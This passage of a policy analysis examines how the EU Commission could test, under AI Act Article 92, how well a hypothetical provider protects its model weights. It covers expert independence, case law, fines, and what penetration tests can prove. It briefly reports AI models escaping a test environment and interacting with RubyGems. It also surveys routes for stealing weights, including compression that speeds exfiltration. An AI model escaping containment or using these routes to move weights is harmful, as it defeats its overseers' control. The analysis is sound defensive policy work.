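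But because so few people are qualified to evaluate these models, Uuk proposed a transition period until 2 August 2028, during which people could move straight from a provider to an evaluator role. For the two years before that date, the Commission would consider only ties to the provider whose model it was evaluating. Afterwards, a conflict of interest with any model provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for a provider.

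The transition period would help an engineer who leaves an AI company to become an evaluator, but not a security firm with continuing clients. It would cover only past ties, and Uuk wanted to ban current ties to any model provider from the start. Birch would have to give up its client before accepting the appointment, which few firms would do for a single test.

The Commission included the declaration of interest that Uuk had found missing from the draft. It did not adopt the transition period or the waiting period afterwards, so an expert could finish testing Larkfield in March and join its security team in April.

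CCIA Europe was more concerned about an expert who evaluates several competitors. It warned that trade secrets could leak, and that giving the companies the same advice could make them more vulnerable. If the expert persuaded five providers to protect their model weights with the same product, one flaw in that product would expose all five.

Using the same expert again has an advantage, though. The Act requires "adequate" protection, and someone who has seen how five companies guard their model weights can judge that better than someone who has seen only one company's approach. The final regulation treats earlier appointments as a factor to consider but does not ban them.

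### Keeping the findings secret

Anyone who reads a report on a successful break-in learns how to repeat it. Independent experts must therefore keep sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission. They must also comply with Article 339 of the TFEU, the treaty rule on professional secrecy.

The Act's rules on confidential data also apply to experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces these rules, which require experts to take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and to delete data as soon as it is no longer needed for its original purpose. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft ignored them. After a test in Oregon, an expert would give the evidence to the Commission and then delete the passwords and screenshots. The Commission could keep what it needed to prove a breach.

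The checks before an appointment are looser. The Commission must "take into account and assess" whether the expert has, or has access to, information security protocols. The regulation sets no minimum standard for those protocols and does not disqualify an expert who does poorly in the assessment. CCIA Europe wanted a strict requirement that the Commission would verify.

The regulation also has no conditions on insurance and certification like those in DORA. The Commission could add similar conditions to a call for experts or a contract, and it would be careless to omit them for anything beyond a configuration review.

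### Objecting to an expert

If Larkfield distrusts the firm that the Commission appoints, it may submit "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The observations must concern the criteria for experts, so Larkfield could argue that the firm lacks AI expertise or is too close to a competitor. The criteria less clearly cover a complaint that the firm protects its own computers badly, although Larkfield could present this as a lack of diligence.

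The Commission may end an appointment on the basis of such observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria, and even then it does not have to. A recent contract between the firm and Larkfield's competitor would not meet this standard, because a contract alone does not prove a lack of independence.

The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose circumstances have changed in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence. Birch could lose its appointment if Larkfield's competitor bought Birch halfway through the test.

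The clause on observations mistakenly cites paragraph 4 of Article 3 instead of paragraph 5, which allows them. A court would almost certainly correct the number, since paragraph 4 deals with data protection and the clause would otherwise have no effect.

Larkfield can object only if it knows who the expert is. The regulation does not specify when the Commission must disclose the expert's name, and it refers to experts already "appointed", so the objection may come late. In a red-team exercise, the few managers who knew about the test could object without alerting the defenders.

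### Staff and advisers

The unit in charge of evaluations had only 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, the Czech site AI Founders reported in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the current team to act on complaints instead of checking every provider.

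A team of that size could ask for Larkfield's list of accounts and compare it with the staff register, but it could not easily spare people for a months-long red-team exercise while also evaluating what models can do. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, but one adviser adds little capacity.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 experts, whom it appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, their expertise includes "cyber offence risks" and "provider cybersecurity". Provider cybersecurity is almost exactly the subject of Article 55(1)(d), and its inclusion suggests that the Commission wanted advice on how well providers protect their models. However, most members work in academia, and the listed expertise doesn't show that any of them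 has run a penetration test.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a separate body that the Commission appointed at the same time (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The forum advises on standards and other problems in applying the Act. ENISA's staff could help officials write the scope of a security test, but a seat on the forum does not make the agency an evaluator.

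### What the outside contracts cover

The AI Office has put more money into outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth EUR 9.08 million for technical assistance with the Office's tasks under Articles 89, 92 and 93. The tender has six lots, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, lists the value and subject of each.

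| Lot | Value in EUR | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.8 million | Whether models help people make or use such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 2 million | Whether models help people find security holes, write hacking tools or scale up attacks |
| Loss of control | 1.8 million | Models that become too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.2 million | Models that manipulate people, for example in conversation |
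| Sociotechnical risks | 1.2 million | Bias, discrimination and threats to free speech or health |
| Agentic evaluation interface | 1.08 million | Software for testing models that act as agents |

None of the lots is for testing a provider's own defences. Under the cyber offence lot, a contractor would test whether Larkfield's model could help someone carry out attacks. The contractor could find that the model writes effective malicious software without learning who can copy the model's weights. That finding would still help the Commission explain why someone would want to steal the model. The loss-of-control work might include testing whether a provider can contain its model, though the description of that work concerns the model's behaviour.

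The contractors' tasks include running workshops to model risks and building new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, according to AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, a German copy of the tender notice. FAR.AI, a research organisation that leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The consultancy Technopolis Group is developing risk models and evaluations for sociotechnical risks.

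Even the work of the AI Office's consortium depends partly on private money. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, is paying for manipulation evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the consortium. It also gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject.

The Commission could still hire a security firm through a separate call or contract. But so far it has spent its money on finding out what models can do, and a penetration test of Larkfield's store would need a different kind of contractor.

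### Evaluators who work inside the company

Another approach is embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines this as an evaluation in which qualified outsiders get "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the idea in January 2027.

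Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, as Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*.

An embedded evaluator could learn things about security that they would miss on a short visit. At Larkfield, the evaluator might notice over two months that managers regularly forget to close accounts, or that engineers share a password when they are in a hurry. A written policy would not reveal these habits. However, a simulated attack would be harder to keep realistic if the defenders worked with the attacker every day.

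The workshop's stated purpose is to discuss how to assess systemic risks. Its published topics include access to monitoring systems, incident records and internal deployment logs. An evaluator would learn a good deal about security from these, but a provider's cybersecurity is not itself a listed topic. The list is open-ended, and the AI Office asks which systemic risks embedded evaluations suit best. Someone could therefore propose weight theft as a source of such risks, but the AI Office has not done so.

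It is also unclear whether embedded evaluators would be independent experts under Article 92. The workshop builds on one from July 2026 about evaluators that providers hire to meet the Code. The AI Office is developing a system to score those evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The invitation to the July workshop expressly excluded experts whom the Commission appoints (European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)). The November invitation neither repeats that exclusion nor mentions Article 92.

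The Commission might be able to embed its own experts without waiting for the workshop. The 2026 implementing regulation already allows employee-level access and sets no maximum length for an evaluation. But the Commission would need stronger reasons for a stay of several months than for requesting one list of accounts.

If Larkfield hired the evaluator itself, the contract would determine how much the evaluator could see. An evaluator hired to study whether the model deceives people might come across the contractor's account and have no right to look further. The AI Office has put a version of this problem on the January agenda, asking how evaluators could widen an assessment after it has begun and who should settle the resulting disputes.

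## How providers could resist a security test

No provider has publicly refused a security test under Article 92, and the Commission does not appear to have asked for one, so any account of such a dispute is partly a prediction. The best evidence is what trade associations have written about access in general, how companies have treated milder requests, and how the EU courts have handled similar disputes in competition law.

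### What companies have said and done

The objections on record come from trade associations such as BSA and CCIA Europe, and they concern evaluations of models, not attacks on a provider's network. Individual AI companies do not seem to have published responses, so it is unknown whether any company would let a Commission expert try to break into its network.

Judging by their behaviour so far, providers seem more likely to resist through slow or partial cooperation than through open defiance. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but that larger ones hesitated to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Commission has since sent information requests to more than 30 companies (The Star (2026), in *EU questions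 dozens of companies using new AI powers*), and no refusal has become public. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### Custody of the weights

BSA objects to sharing weights mainly because, in its view, a demand for access "directly contradicts the strict custody and access controls" that the same regulators expect of developers. It cited a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, that catalogued 38 ways to attack stored weights. BSA also pointed out that anyone with access to weights could retrain the model for another purpose.

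This is a strong argument against sending a copy of the weights to Brussels, because every extra copy gives thieves another target. It is much weaker against a security test. The tester wants to know how Larkfield guards the weights where they are, so moving them would defeat the purpose. An expert can read the list of accounts in Oregon or try to open a weight file without removing anything from the site.

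BSA itself suggested ways to leave the weights with the developer. It noted that the Code of Practice lets evaluators work through an API, on the provider's premises or on secure hardware, and it wanted the Commission to accept the same methods. Larkfield's premises are the obvious place for a configuration review of the Oregon store anyway.

Custody of the evidence is harder after a penetration test. A tester who succeeds knows a working route to the weights, so the tester's notes become worth stealing. Larkfield could reasonably ask the expert to keep those notes on a computer that never leaves Larkfield's building. The Commission would then worry that Larkfield might alter the evidence, but the expert could take away a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change.

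### Trade secrets

BSA also argued that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects weights, and that access to source code could expose proprietary information to competitors. But the Directive does not give Larkfield a right to refuse, because it leaves in place other EU rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities so that those authorities can do their work. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and the treaty rule on professional secrecy binds officials even after they leave their jobs.

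The European Commission's case files are a more realistic source of leaks. Under Article 8 of the Commission's implementing regulation, a provider facing a fine can see the documents in its file once it has received the preliminary findings. If that provider is Larkfield, most of the secrets it sees will be its own. But the Commission might also use Larkfield's test results as a comparison to show that a competitor's protection is inadequate. The competitor would then see only redacted versions, but a limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the originals.

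The Commission may withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and a description of how to access Larkfield's weights should qualify. If it decides to disclose something Larkfield considers secret, Larkfield has only one week to object. CCIA Europe had called that period "particularly short" and asked for extensions in complex cases, but the final text still sets one week.

### Demands from other governments

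BSA warned that compulsory access to weights would encourage similar demands from countries with weaker security, less respect for the rule of law or hostile intentions. CCIA Europe said employee-level access would create "a dangerous precedent".

This argument has more political than legal force. A court would ask whether the Commission needs the access, and the chance of another government copying the demand has little bearing on that. Hostile governments can also make such demands without a European example. Still, once Larkfield has let one foreign authority test its network, it will find it harder to tell another that such tests are impossible. A supervised visit that leaves every file in place would set a much less worrying precedent than sending a disk of weights abroad.

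### Whether a milder method would do

BSA claimed that the AI Office could fully achieve its objectives through controlled API access, jointly agreed tests or secure environments. API access would not be enough for a security test, because prompting the model would not reveal who can read the files in Oregon. Larkfield would do better to argue that the Commission should read documents or review settings before attempting a break-in.

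The test for this argument in EU law is the principle of proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be the least burdensome of the measures that would work, and its burden must not be excessive for what it achieves. No court has yet applied the principle to Article 92. However, the Commission has long experience of investigating companies, as the law firm Orrick (2024) noted, and some of those companies have challenged its methods in court.

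In *Qualcomm v Commission*, case C-466/19 P, the Commission suspected Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, of selling chips below cost to drive out a smaller rival. In 2017, long after setting out its accusations, the Commission demanded more information and threatened a penalty of EUR 580,000 for each day of delay. Qualcomm argued that the request was unnecessary and required too much work. The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 2021. Under this line of cases, information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose that it would help establish whether the suspected breach took place, and a large amount of work does not by itself make a request disproportionate.

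*Deutsche Bahn v Commission*, case C-583/13 P, limited the Commission's ability to use an inspection to pursue suspicions outside its scope. In 2011 Commission officials searched the German railway company's offices because they suspected unfair discounts on electricity for trains. Before the search, the Commission had also told the officials about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals, which the inspection decision did not mention. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. In 2015 the Court annulled the decisions ordering those later inspections because the Commission had briefed its officials on a suspicion outside the scope of the first inspection. The Court rejected the company's argument that the Commission needed a judge's permission in advance.

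A provider could also challenge a request that the Commission has not adequately explained. In 2016, in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P), the Court annulled a demand for information from a cement company because the Commission's explanation was too brief, vague and generic.

Article 92 differs from competition law, but a court would probably borrow these principles. If the Commission explained its concern about former staff, Larkfield could do little to resist a request to see who can read the weight files, because the request would be narrow and closely connected to a suspected breach. Larkfield could also hold the Commission to that purpose. If officials told the expert to look for pirated books in the training data while checking who had access to the weights, Larkfield could cite *Deutsche Bahn* to have any evidence of piracy excluded.

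A penetration test is harder to justify as the least burdensome method. The Commission would have to explain what it could not establish from a configuration review and Larkfield's own test reports. If the review had already revealed the contractor's account, guessing its password would add little to the proof of a breach. The Commission would have a better argument if the settings looked sound but there were signs that an intruder had already got in.

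Larkfield could not refuse merely because a test might prove it had broken the law. In *Orkem v Commission*, case 374/87, the Court held that the Commission may require a company to provide facts and existing documents that could prove a breach, but may not force it to admit one. Letting an expert examine a server is much closer to handing over documents than to admitting a breach.

### From dialogue to an access decision

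A dispute would probably begin with polite discussion. Suppose that in January 2027 the AI Office invites Larkfield to a structured dialogue under Article 92(7). The Office does not have to do this, but it would learn which systems to name in its decision, and Larkfield would get a chance to offer a less intrusive alternative.

| What the Office wants | What Larkfield might offer | Whether the offer is good enough |
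|---|---|---|
| A list of every account that can read the weights | A signed statement that only current staff have access | No, because the Office doubts exactly that |
| A read-only view of the store's settings | A video call in which a Larkfield administrator opens the settings | Mostly, if the official chooses what to open |
| A junior engineer's account in the real store | The same account in a replica | Only if the replica has the same permissions and alarms |
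| An attempted break-in | The full report of a recent test by an outside firm | Often, if the test covered Oregon and took place after the contractor left |

Larkfield should offer the Commission good alternatives to the test, because they would also help it in court. A judge considering whether a milder method was available will want to know what the provider proposed and why the Commission rejected it. A provider that offered only a signed statement would struggle to argue that the Commission ignored its alternatives.

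Larkfield is most likely to refuse outright when asked for access to the unreleased successor. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That statement concerns a provider's duties and does not settle when the Commission may demand access. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Larkfield could therefore give access to the rest of the store but not to the successor's files, and it would have a respectable legal argument for refusing.

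Suppose the talks fail and Larkfield receives an access decision on 1 March 2027, with a deadline of 22 March. It may request an extension before the deadline. Under Article 13 of the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether the request is well supported and whether a delay would harm the investigation. Needing the cloud company's consent in Frankfurt would be a good reason for an extension, but Larkfield would have a much weaker case in Oregon, where a few extra weeks would let it edit the list of accounts before anyone saw it.

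Such a clean-up would make the weights safer, which is part of the law's purpose, but it would not erase an earlier breach. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and the period starts again when it requests access. Old logs or backups could still show that the contractor's account was open.

### Asking the General Court to stop the test

Larkfield could bring an action for annulment before the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first. The access decision should be open to challenge because it imposes a duty and the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring it. Larkfield could argue that the decision gives poor reasons, demands too much, or relies on an implementing regulation that goes beyond what the Act allows. It would have two months and ten days to file, until 11 May. If it missed that deadline, it generally could not contest the access decision later when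 challenging a fine for disobeying it.

The action alone would not postpone the test. EU decisions remain in force while a court considers them, so Larkfield would still have to give access by 22 March unless it obtained a separate order suspending the decision. To get one, it would have to show that its case is at least arguable and that, without the order, it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge would also weigh Larkfield's interest against the public interest in carrying out the test.

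These orders are hard to get. Qualcomm asked for one in its dispute over information and failed. Facebook had some success in 2020, after the Commission demanded internal documents that matched a broad set of search terms. The President of the General Court suspended the demand for documents that contained sensitive personal data and were unrelated to the company's business. The suspension was to last until the Commission set up a virtual data room, where Facebook's lawyers could be present while officials decided which of those documents to put on the file.

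Larkfield could hope for a similar compromise. A judge would probably not stop officials from reading a list of accounts, because they must keep it confidential and could not rely on it if Larkfield later won, but might order them to read it on Larkfield's premises. Larkfield would have a much better case against an attack on live servers, since a court cannot undo a crash or recover a stolen password file.

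A court can also annul part of a decision if the rest still makes sense without it. The Commission should therefore set out the configuration review and the attempted break-in as separate requests, so that the review could survive if the judges rejected the break-in. Larkfield may prefer to allow the review under protest and challenge only the break-in, where its legal position is strongest.

### What a refusal would cost

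If Larkfield refused to give access, the Commission could fine it under Article 101(1)(d) but could not force its way in. In competition cases, national authorities must help inspectors when a company resists, with the police if necessary. Article 92 has no such rule, and the Commission would have even less chance of physically enforcing access in Oregon.

Imposing a fine takes time. The Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives Larkfield at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. The reply is limited to 50 pages, although supporting evidence can go in annexes. BSA had asked for an oral hearing and an independent officer to oversee the procedure, as in competition cases, but the Commission added neither. So Larkfield would have to explain in writing why, for example, scanning a particular server could crash it.

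If Larkfield has an annual turnover of EUR 2 billion, the maximum fine for refusing a test is EUR 60 million, the same as for breaching the cybersecurity duty itself. In competition law, a company risks up to 1% of its turnover for obstructing an inspection but up to 10% for the underlying offence, so a guilty company may be tempted to obstruct. The AI Act removes most of that temptation, at least in theory. But a provider might still rather be fined for refusing than face a public finding that it had left its weights exposed.

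The larger weakness is that a fine does not grow automatically while the refusal continues. The Commission can consider the length of the refusal when it sets the fine, but the fine cannot exceed the maximum. As Uuk pointed out, neither the Act nor the draft regulation specifies when the Commission may impose periodic penalty payments, what procedure it must follow or how high the payments can be. The EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets do set rules for such payments. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. At that rate, Larkfield would owe about EUR 274,000 a day, and the total would pass EUR 60 million after 219 days.

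Uuk treated periodic penalties as an available tool and asked the Commission to add the missing rules to the implementing regulation. The final regulation still mentions them only in its rules on time limits. A court might have struck down a full set of rules anyway, because an implementing act cannot add to the law it is based on. The Court of Justice also held in *Könecke*, case 117/83, that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The passing mention in Article 101 is probably not enough, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

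The Commission could try adopting a second access decision and fining Larkfield again if it refused that too. Larkfield would object that this punishes it twice for the same conduct. The Commission would have a better answer if the second decision concerned a new suspicion or different systems.

The Commission could also threaten Larkfield's sales. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and the implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Interim measures require signs of a breach and a risk of serious damage, so a refusal alone would not be enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restriction is one of the Act's strongest tools but that providers can respond by switching to another model. Larkfield might well keep the new model's weights in the same poorly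 secured storage.

### The United States government

An American provider may also come under pressure from its own government. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds. The suspension affected users in Europe and elsewhere (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) called the order an "Americans-only order". Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". By July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

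In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, until the United States had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. But on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

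The British case differs from a test under Article 92 because British testers relied on voluntary access and wanted to study models before release, whereas the Commission can demand access to models already on the EU market. The US government does not appear to have taken a public position on whether the Commission may access weights or infrastructure. But it has shown that it is willing to decide who may use or test American models, and that its policy can change within weeks.

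Larkfield's legal position would depend on the form of any American intervention. If the White House only asked it not to cooperate, refusing would be Larkfield's choice, and it would have a poor defence against a fine. If the White House issued a binding order, Larkfield could not obey both American and EU law. An order that barred all foreign nationals, like the one that Bloomberg, according to Stan, described earlier in 2026, might even prevent a French expert from logging in at Larkfield's offices in Oregon. EU law would not automatically excuse the refusal, but the Commission would have to consider whether a large fine was proportionate when compliance meant breaking American law.

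Voluntary cooperation has been slow even without such a conflict. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Virkkunen had said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). To avoid a confrontation with Washington, the Commission could begin with an exported list of the accounts in Oregon. An American order restricting access to models would be less likely to cover this list, because it contains no weights and no expert would need to log in.

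## What a security test could and could not establish

Suppose Larkfield agrees in writing to a test. Starting in April 2027, a team of five people working for the Commission spends twelve weeks trying to copy the weights from the Oregon store. Success would show that the weights can be copied, but failure would show only that this team did not manage it in twelve weeks, which is much less than Larkfield will claim.

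### What a successful break-in proves

If a tester guesses the former contractor's password and takes a screenshot of the weight files, Larkfield can hardly deny that the files could be reached this way on that day. Listing everything else that was secure doesn't help Larkfield either, because a thief needs only one way in.

The screenshot doesn't prove that anyone has stolen the weights. The Commission would need logs or other traces of an earlier intruder to show that. The screenshot also doesn't prove that a thief could have sent out such a large file unnoticed, unless the tester managed to send out a dummy file of similar size.

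A break-in also doesn't by itself prove a breach of Article 55, which requires "adequate" protection. Larkfield would struggle to excuse a break-in through a weak password on the account of someone who left a year ago, but it would have a much better defence if the testers had needed its source code and a previously unknown flaw. The Commission therefore needs a record of how the testers got in and what help they had.

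### What a clean result is worth

If the testers find no way in, either there isn't one or they missed it. Some invented numbers show how much this matters.

In a hypothetical group of 100 providers like Larkfield, a strong attacker could take the weights from 50, but nobody knows which. The Commission tests all 100, and its testers find a way in at 40% of the vulnerable providers, or 20. The other 80 get a clean result, although 30 of them are vulnerable. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a provider is vulnerable from 50% to 37.5% (30 out of 80).

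If the chance of a weakness before the test is *p* and the test would reveal it with probability *d*, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The table uses *p* = 50% throughout and assumes that the testers never report a weakness that isn't there.

| Chance that the test reveals an existing weakness | Chance of a weakness after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47.4% |
| 40% | 37.5% |
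| 60% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 95% | 4.8% |

A poor test provides almost no reassurance when it finds nothing. To reduce the remaining chance of a weakness to 10%, the Commission would need a test that reveals almost 89% of weaknesses.

Repeating the test helps only if the second team tries different things. If that team also has a 40% chance of finding a weakness that exists, regardless of what the first team missed, two clean results lower the chance of a weakness to 26.5%. If it uses the same methods on the same servers, it will probably miss the same flaws, and the chance of a weakness will stay close to 37.5%.

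The starting estimate matters too. If the Commission had already concluded from the evidence that Larkfield was 90% likely to be vulnerable, a clean result from the 40% test would lower that estimate only to about 84%.

In practice nobody knows the detection rate, because nobody can count the weaknesses that testers missed. Larkfield could estimate it roughly by planting ten harmless flaws, such as dummy accounts with weak passwords, and counting how many the team finds. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The rate also depends on the attacker, so the same clean result might be good evidence that a system can withstand amateurs but poor evidence that it can withstand an intelligence agency.

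### Which ways of stealing weights a test covers

The detection rate depends heavily on which methods the testers are allowed to try. RAND (2024) drew on published work and interviews with 32 experts to catalogue 38 attack routes in nine categories, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. RAND did not sort the routes by type of test, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each test involves.

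| Category and number of routes | Example | Test most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacking software that lacks a security update | Vulnerability scan for known flaws, penetration test for some unknown ones |
| Misusing real logins (4) | Guessing a password | Penetration test, or a red-team exercise if testers may deceive staff |
| Undermining the access controls (4) | Using a backdoor hidden in login software | Penetration test, but only in part |
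| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights | Configuration review |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Writing a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code | Adversarial prompting and penetration test, in part |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reading signals that leak from equipment | None of the usual tests, but specialist measurements might |
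| Physical access (7) | Plugging in a malicious device | Red-team exercise that includes buildings |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising a supplier's software | Configuration review, for what suppliers can reach |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | Red-team exercise, by simulation only |

A penetration test of the Oregon store would cover the first three categories fairly well and most of the others badly. RAND stresses that extra protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Even if Larkfield's software were flawless, a thief could still take a copy of the weights that an engineer had left on a poorly protected server.

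The catalogue is also incomplete. It covers only the theft of weights, and RAND assumed that there were other routes security experts didn't know about. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 routes for stealing techniques and design know-how. Some of these secrets can leak in a brief conversation or from a screen in view of others. Recital 115 mentions securing algorithms as well as weights, so a test that found no problems with weight storage might leave part of the cybersecurity duty unchecked.

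### Five levels of attacker

RAND also described five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The tests get harder at each level:

- **Level 1** should stop amateurs. Internal reviews are enough.
- **Level 2** should stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. The provider needs outside reviews.
- **Level 3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The provider runs continuous penetration tests, including of its buildings, and hires an elite outside team that can see its designs and code.
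- **Level 4** should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Testers repeatedly try to get the weights out, both by hand and with automated tools.
- **Level 5** should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The provider also searches for serious flaws that nobody has yet discovered.

These levels are useful for setting a test's target, although they are not legal standards and RAND did not present them as a compliance regime. The minimum security goal in the Code of Practice is close to level 3. A well-funded test could provide fairly good evidence about attackers at that level, but much less about level 5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024.

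To help close that gap, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for level 5, with help from security staff at AI companies. The researchers want companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, companies would disconnect the systems that develop and run their most sensitive models from all outside networks. They would keep the weights in still more isolated enclaves, with hardware that limits how much data can leave.

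The draft's planning assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Over two years, 1,000 experts would do about 104,000 person-weeks of work, compared with 60 for the Commission's five testers. Access to Larkfield's designs and code would save the testers a lot of time, but not enough to make up for that difference.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers, and security varies across the industry. The report also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Like a clean test, this is weak reassurance because, as RAND notes, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

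### Agreed limits and danger to live services

A real thief can attack anything, but Larkfield's testers must stay within the agreed scope. They may not open the unreleased successor's files or attack the Frankfurt cloud company's shared software. If the easiest way to the released model runs through the successor's accounts, they will have to stop there.

Many of the limits exist because testing is risky. In Frankfurt, a heavy scan could crash machines that customers are using. Repeated password guesses could lock engineers out of their accounts, and a careless tester could damage a file that the model needs to run. A test can also help a real intruder. Defenders who know about the test may dismiss an alarm that the intruder set off, and a remote-control program that the testers forget to remove would give the intruder a way in.

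Larkfield would be sensible to ask the team to avoid destructive tools, work at quiet times and stop when a named manager tells it to. The Oregon store serves no customers, so a crash there would do less harm, but Larkfield should still check its backups before anyone touches the master copy.

Precautions like these also make the test less revealing. If Larkfield allows only three guesses per account, the team may never find the contractor's weak password. The final report should list what the testers were not allowed to try, so that readers don't assume those attacks were tried and failed.

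### Insiders, suppliers and buildings

Testers can't offer an engineer a real bribe or threaten the engineer's family, but they can log in with an engineer's account and see whether they could copy the weights without a second person's approval. This shows how much damage a corrupt engineer could do, but not how likely any of Larkfield's engineers is to accept a bribe.

Background checks reduce that risk, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and a short test can't show whether they can.

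Larkfield can inspect what it buys, although it can't authorise an attack on its suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues recommend checking a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm, for example, that they reject unauthorised software. They also recommend physically inspecting critical hardware with techniques such as X-rays. But samples can easily miss rare tampering. If one chip in 100 has a hidden flaw and Larkfield examines 20 chips from a large delivery, it has only about an 18% chance of picking a flawed one.

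Physical attacks can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A red team could test whether someone can carry such a cable into Larkfield's offices and plug it in, but only if Larkfield allows it. RAND's catalogue also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which testers could not reasonably simulate at a working data centre.

### Results that go out of date

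A test describes the systems as they were at the time. Larkfield could pass in June, then lose another contractor in July and forget to close that person's account too. The June result would still be useful evidence of Larkfield's security in June, but not in the autumn.

A result can also lose value when attackers improve, even if the provider changes nothing. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and Larkfield's hardware lets only 10 gigabytes leave the store each day. A test confirms that the limit works, so Larkfield concludes that a thief would need 100 days. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a way to make weights more than 16 times smaller with little loss. The method drops the usual requirement that the compressed model run efficiently, which a thief doesn't need while moving the file. If Larkfield's weights were made 16 times smaller, they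 would take up 62.5 gigabytes, and the thief would need less than a week.

The test was still worth doing because anyone can use the measured limit of 10 gigabytes a day in a new calculation, whereas a bare "pass" would have been much harder to update. Measurements would also be useful for testing newer defences that aim to slow theft down. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs so that covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Nobody can run a test for years, but a tester could measure how much hidden data gets past the checks in a week and calculate how long stealing the whole file would take.

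### Alternatives to a break-in by the Commission

The Commission may be able to learn much of what it needs in other ways. The table lists five kinds of evidence and the legal power each seems to require.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main gap | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
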